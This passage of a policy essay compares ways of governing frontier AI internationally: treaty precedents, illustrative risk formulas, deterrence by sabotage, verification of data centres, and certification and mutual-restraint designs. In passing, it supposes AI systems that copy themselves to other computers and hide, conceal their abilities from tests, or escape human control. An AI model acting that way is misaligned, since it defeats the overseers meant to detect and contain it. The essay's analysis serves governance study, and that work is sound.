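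South Africa is the encouraging case. It had secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. In 1993 it admitted to having built the bombs, and it let inspectors go through its production records and visit the sites. They concluded that it had accounted for its material. But inspection worked because the government wanted to be believed, and nobody had forced it to disarm. The Cold War was ending, the Cuban troops that had fought South African forces were leaving Angola, and the white minority government was about to lose power.

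The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its three official sponsors, used it as cover for the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat. The world learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspection, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of its drug companies and its own defensive research. AI companies could raise similar objections to inspections of their data centres.

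The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was the most successful at getting states to join. It took effect only once states with two thirds of the world's consumption had joined, so no early member risked acting alone. Members then restricted trade in the chemicals with states outside, so holdouts lost more as membership grew. China and India still held back until rich countries set up a fund to pay for the switch away from the chemicals. Every state in the UN eventually joined. In 2018, scientists measuring the air noticed that someone was making a banned chemical again. They traced much of it to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell.

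| Case | Who checked | Who enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | The atomic agency, at declared sites | Nobody, until a military coalition fighting over Kuwait had defeated it |
| North Korea | The atomic agency, until 2002 | The Security Council, by sanctions after the 2006 tests |
| South Africa | The atomic agency, with the government's help | Nobody needed to |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | Nobody |
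| Montreal Protocol | Governments, and scientists measuring the air | Members, through trade limits and a fund |

In these cases, states rather than the international body forced other states to comply, when they were willing and able to do so.

Belfield's proposed ban on selling advanced chips to countries with inadequate rules resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade measures. It could work well against most countries, because they can't make such chips. But the two cases differ in two large ways. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes for the banned products, whereas a state that gives up frontier AI may think it is giving up military power. The protocol's members also had little reason to fear retaliation, while China has shown that it can restrict exports of minerals other countries need. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in November 2026 after Washington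 tightened its chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### Punishing a nuclear power

Trade penalties may not stop a state that thinks superintelligence is within reach. The next steps in enforcement would be sabotage and then military force, and the states most likely to build superintelligence have nuclear weapons.

A limited attack could escalate if the target's leaders mistook a strike on a data centre for the start of a larger war. A cyberattack on the data centre's power supply might also spread to military networks. Or the target's leaders might conclude that the attackers meant to keep their country permanently inferior, and decide to fight while they still could. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the US government said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a severe non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure.

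Suppose an illegal project has a chance *r* of causing a catastrophe, a strike has a chance *q* of preventing that catastrophe, and the strike has a chance *w* of starting a nuclear war. Ignoring the small overlap, the strike lowers the total risk only if

*q* × *r* > *w*.

With invented figures, if *r* is 5 per cent, *q* is 50 per cent and *w* is 3 per cent, the strike removes 2.5 percentage points of risk and adds 3. If *r* is 20 per cent and the other figures stay the same, it removes 10 points and still adds 3. Whether the strike reduces total risk then depends on *r*, the number governments are least likely to agree on. A state that puts *r* at 1 per cent will regard the strike as plain aggression, which makes retaliation more likely and so raises *w*.

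This is why people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone accept enforcement that others find reckless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. His conclusion follows if *r* is close to 100 per cent, but probably not if it is 5 per cent.

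The formula leaves out deterrence. A threat that never has to be carried out kills no one, and it may stop many projects from starting. But leaders who make such threats have to look willing to act on them, and may find it hard to back down when someone defies them.

### Relying on sabotage instead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would do without a central enforcer and let rivals restrain one another. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction. Their reasoning is roughly this:

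1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and one that lost control of it could destroy them.
2. Rivals would rather wreck the project than accept either outcome.
3. They have the means, because frontier training depends on large, conspicuous and fragile facilities. They could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to cyberattacks, and in the last resort bomb the site.
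4. Each state knows this about the others.

Conclusion: no state will make an open dash for superintelligence.

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage by rivals already deters each great power from seeking dominance in AI, and proposes ways to make this deterrence more stable. For example, states could make clear which acts would provoke which responses, and keep data centres away from cities.

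The scheme avoids several problems with an authority, since nobody has to sign anything and no official gains command over the world's AI. But *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, criticises the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a visible attack, whereas under this scheme a state would have to attack first, based on what it expected to happen. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind the 2025 draft treaty, wants the danger line drawn earlier than the proposed point, which is when AI largely takes over AI research. He argues that outsiders may not be able to see a project cross that line, and that by then it may be too late to act.

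Sabotage can delay a nuclear programme, but it sometimes makes the programme harder to monitor. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack drove Iraq towards a secret and more determined weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm broke about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could then no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

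Even if mutual sabotage worked perfectly, it would only stop one state from pulling ahead of the others. Two states advancing at the same pace might never be alarmed enough to sabotage each other, and both could still lose control of their AI systems.

The threat of sabotage could also help to create an authority, since a state that fears it has a reason to let inspectors confirm that it isn't cheating. The draft treaty provides for inspection first and disruption as a last resort.

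### What inspectors could check today

Every form of enforcement needs evidence, and large data centres provide a lot of it. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs power lines, cooling equipment and many deliveries. Analysts can use satellite images of the construction, and often of the cooling equipment, to estimate the site's computing power. Sales records help them estimate how many advanced chips a country has. Inspectors inside the building could count the chips and measure their electricity use.

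Small sites would be harder to detect from their power use. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, need about 20 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for electric cars uses.

The hardest thing to verify is what the chips are doing, because the same data center can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a model's owner will not want foreign inspectors to read its code. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance without revealing such secrets, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor them, and protection for whistleblowers. But many of the technologies they describe don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheat. They also warn that verification tools need safeguards against abuse.

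Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese customers had been able to rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An inspectorate would therefore have to check data centres' customer records as well as their buildings.

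States enforcing a treaty could probably detect a new giant data centre today, but they could not reliably prove that a known one was keeping to limits on training. Giving inspectors continuous access and using crude measures, such as slow cables between chips, might partly solve this problem, but states would have to trust one another enough to let the inspectors in.

### Washington, Beijing and the Paris Call

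The US government has repeatedly refused to accept a global authority. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Neither the United States nor China signed the September call or the Paris Call of 9 November.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call. The governments include Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which some early press reports left out. The US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, although the US government did not.

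The declaration's provisions for developers fit a plural regime better than a single authority, because developers are to follow standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Its statement that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks" isn't quite an argument against a single authority, which could still rely on states and companies for much of the work.

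After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

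President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that day that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

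A day later, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

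Trump's two statements can be reconciled, because he rejects rules made by a body above the United States but is willing to consider rules that he negotiates with an equal. The Cold War offers a precedent for such negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed to their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, without a world authority or inspectors on the ground. Each side used its own satellites to count the other's launchers and could leave if the other cheated. AI systems are harder to count than missile launchers, so a similar agreement would probably need inspectors much sooner.

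An incident channel could lower the risk of war by misunderstanding. If an AI system escaped in one country and attacked networks in the other, a quick warning might prevent retaliation. The channel would do little to slow the AI race, which is continuing. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead, and that China was buying few of the Nvidia chips it could still get because it wanted to build its own. If China succeeds, threatening to cut off its chip imports will be much less effective.

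The United States and China arranged the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December a senior Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby, said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to strangle it. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time that year. The two countries' armed forces were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration.

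## When concentration lowers the total risk

A single authority over frontier AI would remove the danger that one careless regulator among many exposes everyone to catastrophe. But somebody might capture the authority, and states might fight over its creation. Although nobody knows how large these dangers are, simple arithmetic can show which matter most and how unlikely capture would have to be for a single authority to lower the total risk.

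### Two formulas

The formulas below are an illustration made for this comparison, not a published model, and all the figures are invented.

Suppose that *n* separate regimes oversee frontier AI during some period. Each has a chance *p* of letting through a system that causes a catastrophe for the whole world. There is also a chance *q* that one power uses AI to subdue the rest for good. If these events are independent,

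plural risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* × (1 − *q*).

A single authority has a chance *e* of letting a disaster through by mistake. There is a chance *c* that someone captures it and sets up a lasting tyranny, and a chance *t* that the attempt to create it causes a catastrophic conflict. Then

central risk = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *t*).

*c* covers every step from capture to permanent rule, so an authority that is captured but only does favours for a company doesn't count.

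With four regimes and *p* = 3 per cent, *q* = 2 per cent, *e* = 3 per cent and *t* = 3 per cent, the chance that all four avoid a disaster is 0.97⁴, or about 0.885. Multiplying by 1 − *q*, or 0.98, gives 0.868, so the plural risk is about 13.2 per cent. The authority's chance of avoiding both error and conflict is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.941. The authority is therefore safer only if 0.941 × (1 − *c*) is more than 0.868, so *c* must be below about 7.8 per cent, which we can call the capture ceiling.

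The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Plural risk | Capture ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 7.8% |
| Two regimes | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Eight regimes | 23.2% | 18.4% |
| *p* = 1% | 5.9% | None: the authority is never safer |
| *p* = 6% | 23.5% | 18.7% |
| *q* = 0 | 11.5% | 5.9% |
| *q* = 10% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| *e* = 1% | 13.2% | 9.7% |
| *e* = 10% | 13.2% | 0.6% |
| *t* = 0 | 13.2% | 10.6% |
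| *t* = 10% | 13.2% | 0.6% |

The number of regimes under which somebody could build a frontier system makes a big difference. Since the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, that number may now be close to two, and the authority would then need a capture risk below 2 per cent. An advocate can reply that training is getting cheaper, so more countries will be able to build such systems later. That is a reason to prepare an authority, but a weaker reason to accept a large risk of capture today.

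The row for *p* = 1 per cent is also awkward for advocates of a single authority. If each of the four regimes cut its error rate to 1 per cent, the plural risk would fall to 5.9 per cent, about what an incorruptible authority would achieve with the original figures. The comparison is a little unfair, because the authority's error rate is still 3 per cent. But even if that rate also fell to 1 per cent, the ceiling would be only 2 per cent. Helping national regulators improve is therefore a serious alternative to replacing them.

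### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume that regimes make their mistakes independently. If all four made the same mistakes, having four would be no worse than having one, and the plural risk would be 4.9 per cent. A single authority that made mistakes at the same rate would then be more dangerous than the four regimes, even if nobody could capture it, because of the risk of conflict while states created it. If half of each regime's 3 per cent risk came from a flaw that all four shared, the plural risk would be 9.2 per cent and the ceiling 3.5 per cent.

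Failures can also spread, which makes separate regimes more dangerous than the formula implies. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak found at one company may work on similar systems elsewhere before any single company's reviewers can respond.

Another assumption is that everyone obeys the authority. If one of the four regimes stays outside and keeps its 3 per cent chance of letting a disaster through, the ceiling falls from 7.8 to 4.9 per cent. If the outsider also still has a 2 per cent chance of subduing the rest, the ceiling falls to 3 per cent.

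The plural formula has no separate term for a war between rivals who fear being overtaken. Adding a 3 per cent chance of one would raise the ceiling to 10.6 per cent, because it would cancel out the risk of conflict in creating the authority. States run the risk of the transition only once, while the other risks continue, so over two periods instead of one the ceiling would be about 9.2 per cent per period, provided that capture didn't become easier as the authority aged.

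The formulas count extinction, war and tyranny as equally bad, which is the hardest omission to repair. If tyranny is *w* times as bad as the others, the expected harm is about 12 + 2*w* under four regimes and 6 + *wc* under the authority, where *c* is the percentage chance of tyranny under the authority. These figures add the small probabilities instead of multiplying, which is close enough here. If tyranny is twice as bad, the ceiling on *c* falls from about 8 per cent to 5. If it is half as bad, perhaps because people might one day escape it, the ceiling rises to 14. However large *w* is, the ceiling stays above 2 per cent, the chance that one power would subdue the others without any authority. So even someone who fears tyranny most should support an authority if it makes tyranny less likely than it would otherwise be.

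### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives probabilities that seem to belong in the formulas. They come from a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

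For each risk in their own area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The experts made these estimates for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody added any safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

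| Risk | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) | 16.6% (95% interval 12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (95% interval 12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |

The survey's intervals are too wide to show which risk is larger. The experts did expect mitigations to reduce the risk from races more than the risk from power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues caution that the risks with the biggest reductions may simply have started higher. That can't fully explain the difference here, since power centralisation started higher and fell less. But the scenario did not specify any policies, so the experts may have had quite different ones in mind.

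Treating 16.6 per cent as the combined chance that separate regimes fail and 18 per cent as *q* is unsound for several reasons. It would put the plural risk at nearly 32 per cent and the capture ceiling at about 27 per cent, which would help the case for a single authority.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely the two risks were to occur together, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. A race could be how one power comes to dominate, so adding the two risks could count some disasters twice. The threshold for catastrophe, which a hundred billion dollars in losses would meet, is also much lower than the end of civilisation or a permanent world tyranny. Saeri and colleagues note that a lasting authoritarian regime might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths, although their scale puts it alongside one million. They also report that forecasting tournaments with much higher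 thresholds, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

The survey defines "power centralisation" as AI concentrating power and wealth in the hands of those who own or control it, including an unfair distribution of the benefits. The 18 per cent describes a danger of the present arrangement, since the term does not refer to a global regulator and business as usual does not include one. Critics of a global authority would therefore also misuse the survey if they cited that figure against one.

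The experts may also be too pessimistic. Some volunteered for the survey, and specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. More importantly, Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work, so the survey provides no estimate of how often a world authority would make mistakes, how easily someone could capture it, or how dangerous it would be to create. It does show that many people who study AI risk take both races and concentrated power seriously, so a plan that deals with only one of them is hard to defend.

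### Conditions for a safer authority

Nobody can supply the numbers, so it is more useful to ask which features of the danger and of the authority would make the total risk lower under one global authority than under many.

A global authority can remove much risk only if one failure anywhere can harm everyone, which is why the plural formula has the exponent *n*. An engineered pandemic can do this, and so can an AI system that escapes human control and copies itself across borders. An unfair hiring tool mostly harms people in the country that allowed it. Giving the authority control over such matters would add to its power without removing any catastrophic risk.

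The mandate should therefore be narrow. A narrow mandate gives anyone who captures the authority less power to use, which lowers *c*, and requires states to give up less, which should lower *t*. The authority's founders would do better to list powers than aims. Officials could stretch an instruction to "prevent catastrophe" to cover almost anything, but would find it harder to stretch a power to inspect data centres above a stated size and forbid training runs there. However, if developers learned to build dangerous systems in much smaller facilities, the authority would have to wait for its members to extend its powers before it could act there.

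The authority should be able to inspect and forbid advanced AI systems, but should not own any. Anyone who seized control of the authority would then gain its offices, files and legal veto but would still need a weapon, so an attempt at tyranny would probably fail before they became too powerful to resist. Inspectors would still have to test developers' models, and could steal one. Theft would be harder if they worked in teams drawn from rival countries and tested the models on the developers' premises.

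Member states should keep control of the police and armies that enforce the authority's decisions. Anyone who captured the authority would then also have to persuade several governments to send those forces. International bodies have mostly depended on states for enforcement, so this condition would require little change. But it also means that an honest authority can't enforce its decisions when its members are unwilling.

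Permitting a system should require several independent approvals, which lowers *e* but also blocks more safe systems. A halt should require the consent of only a few members. Suppose an authority has five members, each of whom notices a real danger 70 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe project 5 per cent of the time.

| Members needed for a halt | Real dangers stopped | Safe projects stopped |
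|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 22.6% |
| Two | 96.9% | 2.3% |
| All five | 16.8% | Almost none |

Letting any two members call a halt is clearly the best of these rules if the members judge independently and honestly. But two allies might call a halt to hold back a rival, so the two should have to show their evidence to the other members, and the halt should end after a few weeks unless a larger number of members vote to continue it.

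The leading powers have to join the authority, because each one that stays out remains a separate source of catastrophic risk. This condition is hard to combine with the previous one. The United States is unlikely to join a body in which two other states can stop its best laboratory, and the same is probably true of China. Both might accept short halts but not permanent refusals. If they will join only if their own projects are exempt, the authority can remove very little risk.

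Finally, the authority's powers should expire unless its members renew them. This protects against lock-in, including the lock-in of a mistaken rule that nobody believes in anymore. It works only if anyone who captures the authority can't also control the renewal, so the members' own legislatures should hold the vote, and the members should keep enough chips and engineers to manage without the authority. If all the powers expired on one date, every company would also know when to have a large training run ready. Letting different powers expire in different years would reduce the incentive to prepare one.

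### Certifying countries instead of companies

Several designs already meet some of these conditions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries that met them, but would not license companies or individual AI projects. The organization would be modeled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and combating money laundering.

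The system would work like this:

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing frontier AI.
2. Each country's own regulator applies them to its companies.
3. The organisation checks the regulators and certifies the countries that comply.
4. Certified countries forbid imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to them.
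5. After some lead time, a country has to write these trade restrictions into its own law in order to be certified at all.

The last step is the cleverest because the penalties are already in national law. International penalties usually fail because each state wants the others to take on the burden of imposing them, but here states would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. The proposal also leaves the use of force to member states and mostly keeps foreign officials out of AI companies, although the organisation could monitor companies directly for countries that lacked the staff. Trager and colleagues want its board to include states with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society, partly to stop anyone from using the organisation for other political ends.

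Certification lowers *p* but doesn't change *n*. If it lowered each regime's chance of failure from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, the plural risk would fall from 13.2 to 5.9 per cent, before counting any risks that the organisation itself created. But a certified regulator could still issue a permit by mistake, and one such permit would be enough for a disaster.

Few countries may be ready for certification. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at evaluating AI systems and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A certifier would have to either exclude most of these countries or approve regulators with little practical capacity.

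The main objection is that the proposal by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI, leaving out systems that governments build for their own armed forces, spy agencies and similarly sensitive uses. They expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector, and thought that military arms control would be slower and harder. Both views were reasonable, but a government could avoid the standards by moving a project into its defence ministry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI laws repeatedly exempt defence and national security, and that governments often regulate these fields through unpublished instruments, so outsiders might not learn which rules applied to the project. If the race is for military advantage, certification would have the least effect on the projects with the strongest reason to take risks.

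The trade penalty also becomes harder to use as AI spreads. Once companies use AI in most of what they make, refusing goods that depend on a country's AI comes close to refusing all its goods. Certified countries could do that to a small economy, but doing it to the United States or China would be extremely costly for them.

### Many institutions and one emergency procedure

A less demanding design would keep today's scattered institutions and add a single procedure for emergencies. The Carnegie Endowment gives three reasons for having many institutions. Different bodies can specialise, for instance in scientific assessment or the military uses of AI. Each can choose its own members, so a small group of capable states can move quickly on one problem while the UN deals with another. And governments can start with informal agreements when a treaty would take too long.

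The reasons for having many authorities are good ones for most AI policy, where nothing terrible happens if two bodies disagree for a year. They are weaker for catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment warns that nobody directs such a system as a whole, and that dissatisfied states can set up rival institutions. It cites cyberspace as an example of how badly discord between major powers can fragment the system. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls instead for a framework centred on the UN. It argues that single countries struggle to restrain AI even though none of them can escape its effects.

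A shared emergency procedure would be a compromise between one global authority and many, and nobody would have to decide in the middle of a crisis who is in charge. Suppose a British laboratory finds that a widely used model can copy itself to other computers and hide there. The laboratory alerts every participating regulator through one channel. The regulators all order the same temporary measures on the same day, such as isolating the model from networks. The measures end after thirty days unless a majority extends them.

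Parts of such a procedure have been proposed. Mehta wants standing groups for different threats, including loss of control, with prepared plans for isolating systems and withdrawing access to them. Members would be independent of the company that reported the problem. Safeguards would also tighten as soon as a test showed that a model had crossed a previously agreed danger level. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report also recommends joint incident reporting and response, and finds particularly clear gaps in how countries exchange warnings and rehearse together.

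If the procedure caught half of the four regimes' failures in time, *p* would fall to 1.5 per cent and the plural risk to 7.7 per cent. The procedure would create little new power, because each regulator would still act under its own law and the measures would soon lapse.

But a race may never set off an alarm, because each laboratory trains only a slightly larger model than the last one did, with slightly less testing. A system that concealed its abilities wouldn't set one off either. The procedure is best suited to dangers that somebody notices while they are still small, and a company that feared a worldwide halt would have a reason to keep quiet about them. Legal protection for people who report problems would help with that secrecy, but not with the gradual race.

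### Deudney's mutual restraint

Both designs still leave each power in charge of its own projects. The political theorist Daniel Deudney has a more ambitious idea, in which powers bind one another without creating a ruler. *The Philadelphian system* (1995) calls this "negarchy", to distinguish it from anarchy, in which nobody has authority over the others, and hierarchy, in which someone does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

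1. People are secure when something restrains violence. It may be a physical barrier, such as an ocean, or an institution.
2. As weapons improve, physical barriers protect people less, and anarchy becomes too dangerous over larger and larger areas.
3. A government strong enough to end anarchy can be just as dangerous to its own people.
4. The members of a union can instead hold powers to block one another, with a centre too limited to dominate them.

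Conclusion: people who can easily destroy one another should form unions based on mutual restraint.

His main example is the American Union between 1787 and 1861. It was something between a single state and a system of separate states, since it had no monopoly on legitimate violence but its members were not fully independent. In 1812, when President Madison called out the militia to fight Britain, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to send theirs. Their refusal was an effective check on the central government, but it also made the war harder to fight.

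In *Bounding Power*, Deudney later extended the argument to nuclear weapons and concluded that security now requires this kind of mutually restraining world government. He accepts the old fear of a world state, but thinks it is a reason to oppose a world hierarchy, not every form of world government.

For AI, mutual restraint might mean that a large training run could begin only if inspectors from several rival states agreed, and that any of those states could stop it once it was under way. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes close to this by requiring both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve certain runs. This arrangement would meet more of the conditions than certification does. It would cover military projects if the states agreed to open them to inspection, and no one would control the whole system. However, its protection depends on the rival states continuing to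 distrust one another, so it would be safer to also give some of the power to block runs to states with no frontier projects of their own.

Takashi Inoguchi's review of *Bounding Power* (2008) raises the main objection, that Deudney does not explain how the world would form such a union. States might need a good deal of violence, or a rather rigid hierarchy, to create a union meant to avoid both. In the formula, *t* represents this problem. If *t* is 10 per cent, the original figures leave almost no room for any risk of capture.

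The American example has troubling features too. The states already shared a language and had recently fought a common enemy, neither of which is true of the United States and China. Mutual restraint also protected slavery, because states that wanted to keep it could block national action against it. When they feared losing that power, they seceded, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The system lasted for over seventy years, which might be long enough for engineers to learn how to make AI safe, but the extra time would not be worth it if the arrangement ended in a war between nuclear powers.

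### Too weak to stop a race?

These limits make an authority less able to stop somebody determined to go ahead, because it has no troops, it can't switch off a rival's systems, and its powers expire. Someone who thinks the race is the main danger could reasonably say that such a body would be safe mainly because it would be too weak to stop the race.

A tightly constrained body might have a 1 per cent chance of leading to tyranny and a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic conflict, while leaving the four regimes in place and preventing only some of their failures. If it prevents half of them, the formulas give a total risk of about 9.6 per cent, slightly lower than the 10.6 per cent for a strong authority with the original figures and a 5 per cent chance of capture. If it prevents only a tenth, the total risk is 13.9 per cent, which is higher than with no body at all. It has to prevent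 about a sixth of the failures to offset the risks it adds.

How many catastrophes a single global authority would prevent depends largely on why the powers are racing. If each would prefer that everyone slowed down, and continues only because it can't be sure of the others, inspectors without enforcement powers may be enough, as long as they can credibly report that nobody is cheating. If a power is racing because it wants to win and expects to, the same report won't stop it and may show it how close it is to winning.

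A partial answer is to keep the body weak and make its members' response strong and automatic, as Trager and colleagues propose for trade. When inspectors reported a violation, or when a state refused to admit them, chip exports to that state would stop under laws that the members had already passed. The inspectors could not relax or extend the penalty, so capturing them would give someone less power than capturing a body that could. Whoever captured them could still frame an innocent state with a false report, which is a reason to require inspectors from several countries to agree on the finding. The response would also do little against a power that made its own chips or could persuade the other members to repeal their laws.
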